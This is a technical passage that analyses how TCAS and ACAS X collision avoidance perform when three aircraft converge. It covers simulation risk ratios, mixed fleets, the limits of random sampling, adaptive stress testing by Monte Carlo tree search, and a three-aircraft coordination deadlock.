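The analysts also measured how the second intruder changed the vertical distance between the ownship and the first intruder. This distance increased in 42 percent of encounters, decreased in 29 percent and stayed the same in 29 percent. It increased when the second intruder was initially closer and TCAS responded with a more restrictive advisory. It decreased when TCAS had already acted on the first intruder and then had to avoid the second. Billingsley and colleagues interpreted these results as a general safety benefit, but the measure does not include the distance to the second intruder. The ownship may have moved closer to the second intruder to get farther from the first.

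### Two figures that do not match

Billingsley and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.1333 for these encounters but do not explain why the counts in their table give a much lower one, about 0.044. The table shows 39,327 + 700 = 40,027 NMACs without TCAS and 700 + 1,055 = 1,755 with it.

The two figures may count different NMACs. The prevented and unresolved NMACs add up to 40,027 in both columns, although a second intruder should add NMACs of its own. These two rows may therefore include only NMACs with the first intruder, while the risk ratio covers both intruders. If so, TCAS failed to prevent 384 NMACs that it would have prevented without the second intruder.

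Asmar and Kochenderfer also simulated TCAS with two unequipped intruders and found a risk ratio of 0.130, which is closer to the higher figure. Their sample was not limited to encounters that activated the multi-threat logic, so the close match may be partly coincidence. Only 14 percent of the NMACs remaining with TCAS in their simulations were induced, compared with 60 percent in the 2009 table. This gap also suggests that the table counts something different.

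To judge the multi-threat logic, Billingsley and colleagues calculated two more risk ratios. The risk ratio would be 0.0272 if TCAS could avoid each intruder as though the other were absent, which is physically impossible because the ownship can fly only one path. It would be 0.7177 if TCAS responded to only one of the two intruders, chosen at random. The multi-threat logic achieves about 85 percent of the improvement from 0.7177 to 0.0272. The remainder does not measure faults in the logic, since even a perfect system could not avoid every conflict between the two manoeuvres.

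TCAS version 7.1 reduced the risk ratio only slightly, from 0.1333 to 0.1327. Some of the improvement came from sandwich encounters in which the ownship was climbing. Version 7.0 issued an advisory to climb more slowly, and the aircraft below was too far away to activate the multi-threat logic. Version 7.1 instead issued an advisory to level off, then also accounted for the lower aircraft and issued a multi-threat level-off, and the vertical distance from both intruders increased.

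### ACAS X with one, two or three equipped aircraft

Asmar and Kochenderfer drew 500,000 three-aircraft encounters from the model. Permuting the roles of the aircraft gave 3 million simulations, or 1.5 million when only one aircraft was equipped. The table compares TCAS with the two versions of the ACAS X prototype, one of which combines costs by taking the largest (min-max) and the other by adding them up (min-sum).

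| Equipped aircraft | System | Risk ratio | NMACs per million | Induced NMACs per million | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | ACAS X, min-max | 0.104 | 1,160 | 143 | 46.0% |
| | ACAS X, min-sum | 0.103 | 1,150 | 154 | 46.0% |
| | TCAS | 0.130 | 1,450 | 202 | 64.2% |
| Two of three | ACAS X, min-max | 0.106 | 1,770 | 311 | 62.0% |
| | ACAS X, min-sum | 0.109 | 1,820 | 333 | 62.0% |
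| | TCAS | 0.117 | 1,950 | 217 | 78.5% |
| All three | ACAS X, min-max | 0.0723 | 1,200 | 44 | 64.5% |
| | ACAS X, min-sum | 0.0729 | 1,210 | 51 | 64.5% |
| | TCAS | 0.0840 | 1,400 | 65 | 80.2% |

The rows for one equipped aircraft include only NMACs involving that aircraft, so they can't be compared with the other rows. ACAS X has a lower risk ratio and fewer alerts than TCAS in every group. Min-sum does slightly better with one equipped aircraft and min-max slightly better with two or three, but min-max always induces fewer NMACs.

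When two aircraft are equipped and one is not, the min-max version of ACAS X induces 311 NMACs per million encounters, 94 (43 percent) more than TCAS. It also leaves about 270 fewer unresolved, so it has fewer NMACs overall. Asmar and Kochenderfer explain that the logic often manoeuvres in response to the other equipped aircraft and moves towards the unequipped one. In many cases it issues a level-off that would have worked if the third aircraft had also been equipped.

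In this group, 77 percent of NMACs involve the unequipped aircraft. The two equipped aircraft have NMAC rates of 1,080 and 1,090 per million. These add up to 400 more than the total rate of 1,770 because an NMAC between the two is counted once for each. So 400 NMACs per million are between the equipped aircraft, and the other 1,370 involve the unequipped one. When the third aircraft also carries ACAS X, induced NMACs fall from 311 to 44 per million.

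Asmar and Kochenderfer also switched off their corrections to the multi-threat logic one at a time. The most useful one prohibits a level-off close to an unequipped intruder. Without it, the risk ratio with one equipped aircraft rose from 0.041 to 0.072. Removing the bonus for not alerting against aircraft that are not yet threats raised the risk ratio from 0.0719 to 0.0777 with three equipped aircraft but slightly lowered it with one. The correction for manoeuvres that cross another aircraft's altitude helped a little with one or two equipped aircraft and made almost no difference with three.

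These tests used the 500,000 encounters without permuting the roles. With three equipped aircraft, permuting the roles barely changes the risk ratio, from 0.0719 to 0.0723. With only one equipped aircraft, it raises the risk ratio from 0.041 to 0.104, so the result depends heavily on which aircraft carries the system. Billingsley and colleagues also permuted their encounters, which may be another reason for the gap between 0.044 and 0.1333, but neither report confirms this.

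### Mixed fleets

Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested combinations of TCAS and ACAS X. The table covers encounters in which all three aircraft are equipped, and it lists the highest-priority aircraft first.

| Systems, in order of priority | Risk ratio | Induced NMACs per million |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, TCAS, TCAS | 0.0840 | 65 |
| TCAS, TCAS, ACAS X | 0.0817 | 116 |
| TCAS, ACAS X, TCAS | 0.0792 | 70 |
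| ACAS X, TCAS, TCAS | 0.0781 | 53 |
| TCAS, ACAS X, ACAS X | 0.0774 | 89 |
| ACAS X, TCAS, ACAS X | 0.0757 | 78 |
| ACAS X, ACAS X, TCAS | 0.0744 | 49 |
| ACAS X, ACAS X, ACAS X | 0.0723 | 44 |

Each additional ACAS X aircraft lowers the overall risk ratio, and Asmar and Kochenderfer conclude that ACAS X and TCAS work together successfully. However, four of the six mixed combinations induce more NMACs than three TCAS aircraft do. The worst combination, in which two TCAS aircraft have priority over one ACAS X aircraft, induces 116 NMACs per million, 79 percent more than three TCAS aircraft. In mixed groups, induced NMACs are always more common when the lowest-priority aircraft carries ACAS X than when it carries TCAS.

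Transponder addresses are unrelated to the type of collision avoidance system, so airlines cannot choose the safer order. The increase may occur because a low-priority ACAS X aircraft has to fit in with choices that its cost table did not account for, but Asmar and Kochenderfer do not investigate the cause. In their two-aircraft tests, mixing the systems caused no such increase. Both mixed pairs had far fewer induced NMACs than two TCAS aircraft, and the pair in which TCAS had priority also had fewer than two ACAS X aircraft.

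### Why results for two and three aircraft are hard to compare

When every aircraft carries ACAS X, the risk ratio is 0.00326 with two aircraft and 0.0723 with three, about 22 times as high. For TCAS, it is 0.00881 with two aircraft and 0.0840 with three, about 9.5 times as high.

The two-aircraft and three-aircraft encounters came from different models, so the 22-fold difference in ACAS X's effectiveness cannot be attributed to the third aircraft alone. Without a collision avoidance system, about 0.3 percent of the two-aircraft encounters ended in an NMAC, compared with about 1.7 percent of the three-aircraft ones. Three aircraft form three pairs that can come too close. The additional pairs alone should not raise the risk ratio, since they add NMACs both with and without the system. But the three-aircraft encounters may be harder to resolve, and some of the simulated arrangements may be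 rare or absent in real traffic.

A fairer test adds a second intruder to the same encounter. In Billingsley and colleagues' table, this raised NMACs with TCAS from 519 to 1,755, a factor of 3.4. This comparison is also limited because the second intruder both creates a new collision risk and restricts the ownship's escape from the first.

Comparing TCAS and ACAS X on the same set of encounters is more reliable. The risk ratio of ACAS X is 63 percent lower than TCAS's with two equipped aircraft, but only 14 percent lower with three. Pairwise tests would therefore exaggerate how much the ACAS X prototype improves safety when three aircraft converge.

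The results also allow a rough estimate of the share of NMACs that could come from three-aircraft encounters. If all aircraft carried ACAS X and three-aircraft encounters were as common relative to pairwise ones as multi-threat encounters were in the radar data, a million encounters would include about 9,400 with three aircraft, or less than 1 percent. Those would produce about 11 NMACs, more than half of the total, and the other 990,600 encounters would produce about 9.

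This estimate assumes that the encounter models are realistic and that every aircraft has collision avoidance equipment, which greatly reduces the risk in pairwise encounters. Billingsley and colleagues write that the risk from multi-threat encounters in US airspace is not precisely known but is lower than the risk from single-threat encounters. The calculation shows that it may no longer be lower if collision avoidance becomes good enough with two aircraft.

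### Pilots and sensor errors

Neither study of three-aircraft encounters varied how pilots respond in them. Asmar and Kochenderfer varied this only in two-aircraft encounters. The risk ratio of ACAS X rose from 0.0033 to 0.0074 when the pilot of the aircraft with priority took 7 seconds to respond to the first advisory and 5 seconds to respond to later ones, instead of 5 and 3 seconds. It rose to 0.038 when this pilot did not respond at all. TCAS had a higher risk ratio than ACAS X in each case.

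Researchers at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) have studied these effects in more detail using agent-based models, which represent each aircraft's sensors, collision avoidance system and pilot separately. Random errors in one part can affect all the others as the encounter develops. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that can include any number of aircraft, but the published results cover only pairs. The paper cites a study of recorded advisories that estimated the overall probability of a pilot response at 56 percent.

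In one encounter simulated by Stroeve and colleagues, two level aircraft would collide without intervention. When pilots always responded, neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa had an NMAC in 10,000 simulations, even with sensor errors and varying delays. When pilots had an 80 percent chance of responding to each advisory, 0.58 percent of the TCAS simulations and 1.14 percent of the ACAS Xa simulations ended in an NMAC. ACAS Xa had more NMACs despite a larger average vertical distance. The researchers do not treat this as a general comparison of the two systems because it comes from a single encounter.

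In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, Stroeve (2023) later compiled statistics on four sets of 50,000 encounters, again with two aircraft each. Pilot behaviour usually had the largest effect on the NMAC rate, the shape of the flight paths mostly came second, and sensor errors usually mattered least. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* explains these statistics with examples.

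A late response to an advisory can be worse than none. In one example, two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally, and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded late instead, the system reversed its first advisory just as the aircraft had begun to follow it. That aircraft then descended towards the other, which had started to climb, and they had an NMAC.

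Stroeve also criticises the common practice in safety studies of simulating an encounter without altitude errors and then adding a random error to the final vertical distance. This ignores the possibility that the error would have changed the advisory. Simulating the errors during the encounter raised the estimated NMAC probability for ACAS Xa by 63 percent in encounters with horizontal turns, by 20 percent in those with changes in vertical speed, and by 10 percent in those with both. For TCAS the increases were between 5.6 and 8.0 percent. Stroeve suggests that the designers of ACAS Xa may have tuned it too closely to the simplified tests.

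Delays can also cause problems before an encounter becomes urgent. In another simulation, two drones with ACAS Xu converged at a 45-degree angle and the same speed, and their remote pilots followed its guidance on keeping a safe distance after a 12-second delay. The drones kept pushing each other off course, and neither reached its destination. A third aircraft would add another pilot, another set of sensors and two more pairs that have to avoid each other, but the NLR results do not show how much worse this would make the problem.

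### What random sampling costs and misses

If an encounter ends in an NMAC with probability p, an analyst needs 1/p random samples on average to see one. After N samples, the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(Np), which is why a 10 percent error requires 100 NMACs. The table applies these formulas to Asmar and Kochenderfer's results for ACAS X, assuming equally weighted samples.

| Event, with all aircraft equipped | Rate per million | Samples per event | Samples for a 10% error |
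|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC with two aircraft | 9.56 | About 105,000 | 10.5 million |
| NMAC with three aircraft | 1,200 | About 830 | 83,000 |
| Induced NMAC with three aircraft | 44.4 | About 22,500 | 2.3 million |

Random sampling is therefore enough to find NMACs with three aircraft. When analysts simulate these encounters separately, random sampling finds NMACs over 100 times faster than in pairwise encounters. Three million simulations would yield about 3,600 NMACs. Random sampling also found the larger number of induced NMACs near unequipped aircraft and the increase in some mixed fleets.

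Sampling is much less effective at finding a rare sequence of events that reveals a specific fault. Suppose that such a sequence occurs once in 100 million encounters. The chance of seeing it at least once in 3 million independent samples is

1 − e^(−0.03) ≈ 3 percent.

An analyst would need about 69 million samples for an even chance of seeing the failure and 300 million for a 95 percent chance, and would then have to recognise it among hundreds of thousands of more ordinary NMACs. A failure this rare adds almost nothing to the risk ratio, but the underlying fault may cause more NMACs when pilots or sensors behave differently than in the simulation.

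Later validation studies have used much larger samples. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) compared a revised version of ACAS Xa with TCAS on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, generated from a statistical model of European traffic. A larger sample makes estimates more precise, but it cannot correct for situations the encounter model leaves out.

Encounters with four or more aircraft are one such gap in the US studies. They made up less than 5 percent of the 3,803 observed multi-threat encounters, or fewer than 200 cases. Analysts could add a fourth aircraft in the same way as the third, but the model would then include only 3 of the 6 relationships between pairs of aircraft, and with seven aircraft only 6 of 21. Asmar and Kochenderfer did not test more than three aircraft and recommend testing larger encounters.

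Analysts can also design encounters that are likely to make the system fail. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes an encounter generator, FTEG, that stresses the TCAS logic in this way. Analysts can study why the system fails in these encounters, but they cannot use the failure rate to estimate the risk in real airspace. Asmar and Kochenderfer write that a first attempt at stress testing their multi-threat logic revealed areas that needed improvement.

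## How adaptive stress testing searches a three-aircraft encounter

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure, unlike encounters that analysts design to make a system fail, which don't take likelihood into account. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X. Lee and colleagues gave a fuller account in a 2020 journal article.

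Likelihood matters because a simulator can nearly always reach a failure if its pilots may do anything. One pilot could dive at another aircraft just before they pass, and no system could prevent the NMAC. AST therefore looks for the path that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, provided that the path ends in an NMAC.

Here sₜ is the situation at second t, xₜ is the set of commands the pilots choose for themselves in that second, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of those commands. Because commands vary continuously, the density is not itself a probability and serves only to compare paths.

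### Steering a simulator through its random numbers

The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program. The researchers could start it, advance it one second at a time and read its advisories, but they could not see its internal state, such as its tracks of other aircraft. AST treats both this program and the simulator around it as black boxes.

The search controls the simulator by choosing seeds for its random numbers. A seed is the starting value for the formula that generates the numbers, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Before each one-second step, the search picks a seed, which the simulator uses to draw the pilots' commands. The simulator then runs the collision avoidance system on each aircraft, moves the aircraft forward, and returns the likelihood of the commands, whether an NMAC occurred, and the miss distance.

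If the search picks every seed at random, the commands occur as often as the pilot model predicts, which is ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. AST differs only in reusing seeds that have led to promising results. When it finds an NMAC, a list of at most 50 seeds is enough to reproduce the whole encounter.

Controlling seeds also limits the search, because one seed sets the commands for all the aircraft at once and neighbouring seeds produce unrelated commands. If a seed almost leads to an NMAC, the search cannot make one aircraft turn slightly harder. It can only keep that seed and try different ones in the seconds that follow. AdaStress, a later AST package documented on JuliaHub, also has a "gray-box" mode, in which the search samples the random variables directly.

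### The reward

AST finds good seeds by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which choices lead to a high total reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as follows:

- at each step before the end: log p(xₜ | sₜ)
- at the end, if an NMAC occurred: a fixed bonus
- at the end, if no NMAC occurred: −d, where d is the miss distance

The logarithms turn the product of likelihoods into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. All paths that end in an NMAC get the same bonus, however close the aircraft come, so the more likely of two such paths always has the higher total.

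The 2015 paper began with a simpler reward, which gave 0 for an NMAC and minus infinity for any path without one. This reward scored a 300-foot miss the same as a two-mile miss, so the search was little better than random sampling until it happened upon its first NMAC. The table compares the two rewards on four invented paths, with the bonus set to 0 and distances in feet.

| Path | Likelihood | Total with the first reward | Total with the miss distance |
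|---|---|---|---|
| Misses by 2,000 feet | 10⁻⁶ | −∞ | −2,014 |
| Misses by 300 feet | 10⁻¹² | −∞ | −328 |
| Unlikely NMAC | 10⁻¹⁶ | −37 | −37 |
| Likelier NMAC | 10⁻⁸ | −18 | −18 |

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) lists the aircraft study as having an infinite penalty and no such guidance. That matches the first reward, but Lee and colleagues state that they used the miss distance in all their ACAS X experiments.

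The papers do not give the size of the bonus or the unit of distance. The unit is probably feet, because the average totals for two-aircraft searches are plotted on a scale from −2,200 to −1,400, while the log-likelihoods reported for individual NMACs are only about −8 to −43. If so, the bonus hardly matters, because a path without an NMAC has a miss distance of at least 100 feet. An NMAC would have the higher total even with no bonus, unless it were less likely by a factor of about 10⁴³.

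The miss distance is the straight-line distance between two aircraft at their closest point. Lee and colleagues' statement that it reaches its minimum at an NMAC is only approximately true. Two aircraft that pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically have an NMAC at a distance of 453 feet. If one instead passes 150 feet directly above the other, they are closer, but there is no NMAC. The penalty therefore guides the search towards close passes in general, and whether a close pass is an NMAC depends partly on chance.

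Three aircraft form three pairs, and neither the 2015 paper nor the later one defines the miss distance for this case. The smallest of the three distances is the natural choice, since an NMAC between any two aircraft counts as a failure. Suppose the pairs miss by 200, 3,000 and 3,000 feet on one path, and by 900 feet each on another. The first path ranks higher if the search uses the smallest distance, but using the sum would reverse the order. Using the smallest distance would therefore tend to favour failures between two aircraft, with the third perhaps only nearby, while using the sum would draw all three together.

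The reward also does not distinguish between induced and unresolved NMACs, so telling them apart takes a second simulation without the system. Lee and colleagues' related method, differential adaptive stress testing, runs two simulators on the same seeds. It rewards an NMAC with the system under test and penalises one with a baseline system. If the baseline had no collision avoidance system, this method could search for induced NMACs directly. The researchers used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, but only in pairwise encounters.

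### Building the search tree

The algorithm that chooses the seeds is Monte Carlo tree search, which became widely known through programs that play the board game Go. It builds a tree whose root is the start of the encounter. Each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation that a series of seeds leads to. One iteration simulates one complete encounter:

1. The search restarts the simulator from the same initial positions.
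2. At each node already in the tree, it either draws a new seed or reuses an earlier one.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there.
4. From that node on, it picks seeds at random until an NMAC occurs or 50 seconds have passed.
5. It updates the average reward of each seed that it chose inside the tree, counting the rewards from that second to the end.
6. If the total reward is the highest so far, it saves the complete list of seeds.

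When the search reuses a seed, it takes the one with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q(s, x) is the average reward after choosing seed x at node s, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has chosen x there. The second term is a bonus for seeds that the search has seldom tried. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. After 1,000 visits to a node, a seed tried once gets a bonus of about 263, and one tried 100 times gets about 26. If distances are in feet, the search would choose the seed tried once unless its average result was more than about 237 feet worse.

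Because Q is an average, a branch can score low even if it contains a failure. Suppose ten simulations through one seed produce nine misses by 1,500 feet and one NMAC, and ten through another all miss by 1,200 feet. The averages are about −1,350 and −1,200, so the search favors the second seed, although only the first has led to an NMAC. Step 6 saves the best path separately, so that NMAC is kept, but the search may not look for a more likely one nearby.

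### Limiting the number of branches

There are so many possible seeds that if the search always drew a new one, it would never follow the same branch twice, and its averages would mean nothing. Progressive widening prevents this by adding a new seed at a node only if the number of seeds already there is less than

k × N^α,

where N is the number of visits to the node. Lee and colleagues use k = 0.5 and α = 0.85. The limit is about 4 seeds after 10 visits, 25 after 100, and 0.5 × 1,000^0.85, or about 177, after 1,000.

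If the search spread 1,000 visits evenly over 177 branches, each branch would get five or six. That is enough for only about two branches at the next second, so the tree would cover only the first few seconds of the encounter, and random seeds would determine the rest. In practice, the search returns more often to branches with good results. A plot in the 2015 paper shows that after 1,000 iterations the tree is broad near the root and deep in several places. Each iteration adds at most one node, so the tree still needs about 40 iterations along a single path to reach an NMAC 40 seconds into the encounter.

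### Returning to a state the search cannot read

AST cannot set up a situation directly, as a Go program can set up a board position, because it cannot read or restore the internal state of the ACAS X prototype. It relies on the seeds instead. They determine everything random in the simulator, so the same seeds always lead to the same state. The search identifies a situation 12 seconds into the encounter by the 12 seeds that led to it, and returns there by restarting the simulator and replaying them.

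This works only if every random process in the simulator takes its numbers from the generator that the search controls. It also means every iteration simulates the encounter from the beginning. A search of 1,000 iterations, each lasting up to 50 simulated seconds, therefore takes up to 50,000 simulated seconds.

The published searches may have taken more computation than they appear to, because the two papers describe different procedures. In the 2015 version, the search runs for a set number of iterations, fixes the best seed for the first second, then does the same for each later second. In the later version, the search always begins at the start of the encounter and returns the best path it has seen. Both papers report the same settings and the same share of encounters with an NMAC. If the 2015 procedure produced these results, each search may have used up to 50 times as many simulations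 as the iteration count suggests.

### The three-aircraft simulation

The table compares the settings for encounters with two and three aircraft.

| Setting | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Initial positions | Encounter model fitted to US radar data | Star model |
| System on every aircraft | ACAS Xa prototype 0.8.5 | The same |
| Sensors | No noise | No noise |
| Pilot response | 5 seconds, then 3 seconds | The same |
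| Longest simulation | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Iterations per encounter | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Encounters searched | 100 | 100 |

The Star model places the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for its centre, so three aircraft approach from directions 120 degrees apart. It draws their initial speeds, altitudes and vertical speeds uniformly from set ranges, which the papers do not give. It starts them far enough away that, without intervention, they would cross the centre at about 40 seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 knots would start about 20,000 feet away.

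This arrangement guarantees that all three aircraft converge horizontally at the same time, which is rare in real traffic. It leaves out other multi-threat encounters, such as one aircraft overtaking another while a third crosses above them. The share of Star encounters in which the search finds an NMAC is therefore not an estimate of risk in real airspace. It also can't be used to judge whether a third aircraft makes failures more common, because the two-aircraft searches used different initial positions and twice as many iterations.

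The simulator draws the initial positions once and keeps them fixed throughout the search, so the likelihood of a path covers only what the pilots do afterwards, not how often three aircraft would reach those positions. The pilots' commands come from the radar-based model for pairwise encounters, even when there are three aircraft. The most likely failure in a Star encounter is therefore the one in which the pilots fly least unusually from an artificial start.

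### What the search can and cannot vary

The search controls only the manoeuvres that pilots choose themselves. Before an RA takes effect, these include turns, climbs, descents and changes in speed. Afterwards, the pilot's vertical speed follows the advisory, but the search can still vary speed and turns.

A simulated pilot obeys the first RA after five seconds and any later one after three. The search cannot make the pilot ignore an RA or respond later than this. During the first delay, the pilot continues with the original plan, so the search can make an aircraft descend for five seconds after an instruction to climb. During a later delay, the pilot keeps following the previous RA. If a second RA arrives within two seconds of the first, the pilot skips the first.

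These limits exclude much of what can go wrong in flight, including the pilot behaviour that usually mattered most in Stroeve's pairwise simulations. Lee and colleagues' search varies the flight paths but holds the pilots' response and the sensors constant. The sensors measure range, bearing and altitude without noise, although the system must still estimate an intruder's vertical speed from successive altitude readings. Every aircraft carries ACAS X, so the search also leaves out unequipped intruders, a major source of NMACs in random simulation.

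The narrow scope makes the results easier to interpret, since an NMAC in these searches cannot result from a disobedient crew or a faulty sensor. The encounter may still require unrealistic flying, because the simulator does not model traffic advisories. Lee and colleagues point out that these warnings make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft even rarer than in their pilot model.

If a search ends without an NMAC, either none was possible from that start or the search missed it. Katz and colleagues note that stress testing cannot guarantee safety because it may not cover every scenario. A search that does find an NMAC may also have missed a likelier one. Koren and colleagues write that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure, but they warn that AST can settle on a path that is only locally optimal. Tree search of this kind approaches the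 true optimum as the number of iterations grows without limit, but that gives little indication of how close it is after 1,000 iterations.

### Search against random sampling

Lee and colleagues compared AST with Monte Carlo sampling on 100 encounters, all with two aircraft. Both methods had the same computing time on a laptop, and each returned the path it found with the highest total reward. Limiting both methods by time instead of the number of simulations was fair to Monte Carlo sampling, because AST also spends time managing its tree.

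AST found NMACs in a growing share of the encounters as the time limit rose to about 2,500 seconds. Random sampling found none at any time limit. AST's best paths also had higher total rewards on average. This is strong evidence that AST searches pairwise encounters more effectively than random sampling does with the same computing time.

The researchers did not repeat the comparison with three aircraft, where random sampling should do better. Asmar and Kochenderfer found NMAC rates for an earlier prototype with every aircraft equipped. At those rates, 200,000 random simulations of two aircraft (equivalent to 2,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters) would produce about 2 NMACs, while 100,000 simulations of three aircraft (equivalent to 1,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters) would produce about 120.

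These figures are rough because Asmar and Kochenderfer drew new initial positions for every simulation and did not use the Star model. Running the same 100 Star encounters with random seeds for the same computing time would have measured how many of the three-aircraft failures random sampling also finds. AST did find failures with three aircraft, including a coordination deadlock, so such failures exist in the simulator, but without that comparison it is unclear whether finding them required a search.

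## What the search found with three aircraft

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing (AST) to search 100 three-aircraft encounters and 100 two-aircraft encounters. They found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 25 of the three-aircraft encounters and 18 of the two-aircraft encounters. These rates are not comparable because the two sets of searches used different starting positions and numbers of iterations. Even with matching set-ups, chance could easily produce a gap of 7 percentage points, since its standard error is about 6 points.

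Some of the failures involved a coordination deadlock among all three aircraft, and in others an aircraft was caught between threats above and below. The rest resembled failures that also occur with two aircraft. Lee and colleagues do not say how many NMACs were in each group.

### The coordination deadlock

In the deadlocks, every aircraft received a multi-threat advisory, and all had to fly at the same vertical speed. Lee and colleagues plot one example, in which the aircraft converge from three directions at altitudes between about 7,200 and 7,700 feet. One aircraft first receives an advisory to descend, another to climb, and the third to climb through another aircraft's altitude. Multi-threat advisories then replace all three, requiring two crews to keep their vertical speed within limits and the third to level off. The pilots comply, so the aircraft gain no vertical separation as they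 keep closing horizontally, and an NMAC occurs at 38 seconds.

The fault is in the coordination messages, which equipped aircraft exchange in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives contradictory instructions from two others stays level while one of them climbs and the other descends. In the deadlock, all three receive contradictory instructions, so they all stay level and none moves out of the way.

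Levelling off is harmless if the aircraft are already far enough apart in altitude, so a deadlock leads to an NMAC only when at least two of them are within about 100 feet of each other vertically. Deadlocks that end safely may be more common, but the search would not report them because it looks only for NMACs.

### Why it takes three aircraft

Two aircraft cannot deadlock in this way because coordination between them decides which one passes above the other, and either result is workable. Three aircraft A, B and C form three pairs, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Lee and colleagues do not set out these combinations.

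| A and B | B and C | A and C | Order from top to bottom | Contradictory instructions for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above | B above | A above | A, B, C | B |
| A above | C above | A above | A, C, B | C |
| A above | C above | C above | C, A, B | A |
| B above | B above | A above | B, A, C | A |
| B above | B above | C above | B, C, A | C |
| B above | C above | C above | C, B, A | B |
| A above | B above | C above | None | A, B and C |
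| B above | C above | A above | None | A, B and C |

Six combinations put the aircraft in a vertical order, and only the middle aircraft receives contradictory instructions. Each of the other two combinations forms a cycle. In one, A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A. A sends B an instruction not to climb, B sends the same instruction to C, and C sends it to A. Each aircraft also sends an instruction not to descend to the aircraft that should pass above it, so all three receive both instructions.

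The pairs do not choose at random, so two cycles in eight combinations do not mean that a quarter of three-aircraft encounters deadlock. If the higher aircraft in each pair always stayed on top, a cycle would be impossible at any given moment. It would also be impossible if the aircraft with the lower transponder address always went above. Any single ranking applied to all three pairs puts the aircraft in order, so a cycle needs at least one pair that departs from the ranking the other two follow. The crossing climb in the plotted encounter may have been such a departure, although Lee and colleagues do not list the messages.

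Timing can also create a cycle, because the pairs may not coordinate at the same moment. Suppose each pair leaves its higher aircraft on top:

1. At 15 seconds, A is at 7,500 feet and B is level at 7,450 feet, so A gets the upper position.
2. At 17 seconds, C is at 7,400 feet, so B gets the upper position over C.
3. At 20 seconds, A has descended to 7,440 feet because its pilot has not yet responded to the first advisory. C has climbed to 7,445 feet, so C gets the upper position over A.

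Each choice is reasonable at the time, but together they form a cycle.

Larger groups have more ways to form a cycle. Four aircraft have six pairs and 64 combinations, and only 24 of these produce a vertical order. The other 40 contain at least one cycle of three aircraft, though these combinations do not always leave the fourth aircraft without an escape.

### Breaking the deadlock

An aircraft cannot determine from the messages it receives whether it is in a cycle. In the order A, B, C, the middle aircraft receives one instruction not to climb and one not to descend, as it would in a deadlock. Levelling off is correct in that order but dangerous in a deadlock. To distinguish the two, the system would have to check whether the other two aircraft are actually moving away.

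Reversing one pair is enough to break a cycle. In the first cycle, C should pass above A, so reversing that pair gives the order A, B, C from top to bottom. But reversing all three pairs at once creates the opposite cycle. The aircraft therefore need a rule for choosing which one acts first, which could be based on transponder addresses.

They would also need to act in time. At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft takes four seconds to climb 100 feet. If responding to a later advisory takes three seconds, that advisory has to come at least seven seconds before the aircraft meet, plus the time needed to build up vertical speed.

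In 2015, Lee and colleagues reported that the development teams for both TCAS and ACAS X were addressing the deadlock. Their 2020 article repeats this, but neither publication describes a fix or names a version that includes one. RTCA accepted ACAS X as a standard in September 2018, between the two publications, so its acceptance does not show whether the approved logic resolves the deadlock.

Any fix also has to work with older equipment. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, a change to the international rules for these systems, presents ACAS X as a fully interoperable alternative to TCAS version 7.1. A new message describing a plan for the whole group would not be enough if one of the three aircraft still carried TCAS and could not interpret the message. Changing how one aircraft responds to the existing messages would be easier to introduce.

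### Threats above and below

In another plotted encounter, aircraft 1 is between the other two from 10 to 36 seconds, with aircraft 3 below it and aircraft 2 descending towards it from above. Its system issues advisories to climb, then to climb through the altitude of aircraft 2, and finally to climb faster. An NMAC occurs at 39 seconds.

Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X directed aircraft 1 to cross aircraft 2's altitude instead of staying between the two threats. Stopping aircraft 2 from descending would probably have required a much earlier advisory. They call the scenario a somewhat unfair test, and in the later article they write that it is unclear whether any satisfactory solution exists.

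The need for an earlier alert suggests a known limitation of utility fusion, which cannot trigger an alert earlier than the system would for one of the intruders alone. But Lee and colleagues did not test whether this limitation caused the NMAC. They could have done so by replaying the pilots' commands with an earlier alert. If no earlier alert prevented the NMAC, the problem would be the encounter itself.

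### Failures that also occur with two aircraft

Many of the causes the researchers found in pairwise encounters also appeared with three aircraft. One is an altitude crossing during the pilot's response delay. In a two-aircraft example, the system issues a climb advisory to aircraft 1 when aircraft 1 is above aircraft 2, but the aircraft cross in altitude before the pilot responds. Aircraft 1 then starts its climb from below. The system reverses the advisory, but the next response delay leaves too little time, and an NMAC occurs at 36 seconds.

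Some pilots manoeuvred hard against an advisory during the response delay before complying. In some encounters, two aircraft approached each other in level flight at safely separated altitudes, then one suddenly climbed or descended towards the other just before they passed. ACAS X could resolve most cases in which a pilot initially flew against an advisory, and the remaining NMACs usually required very aggressive manoeuvres.

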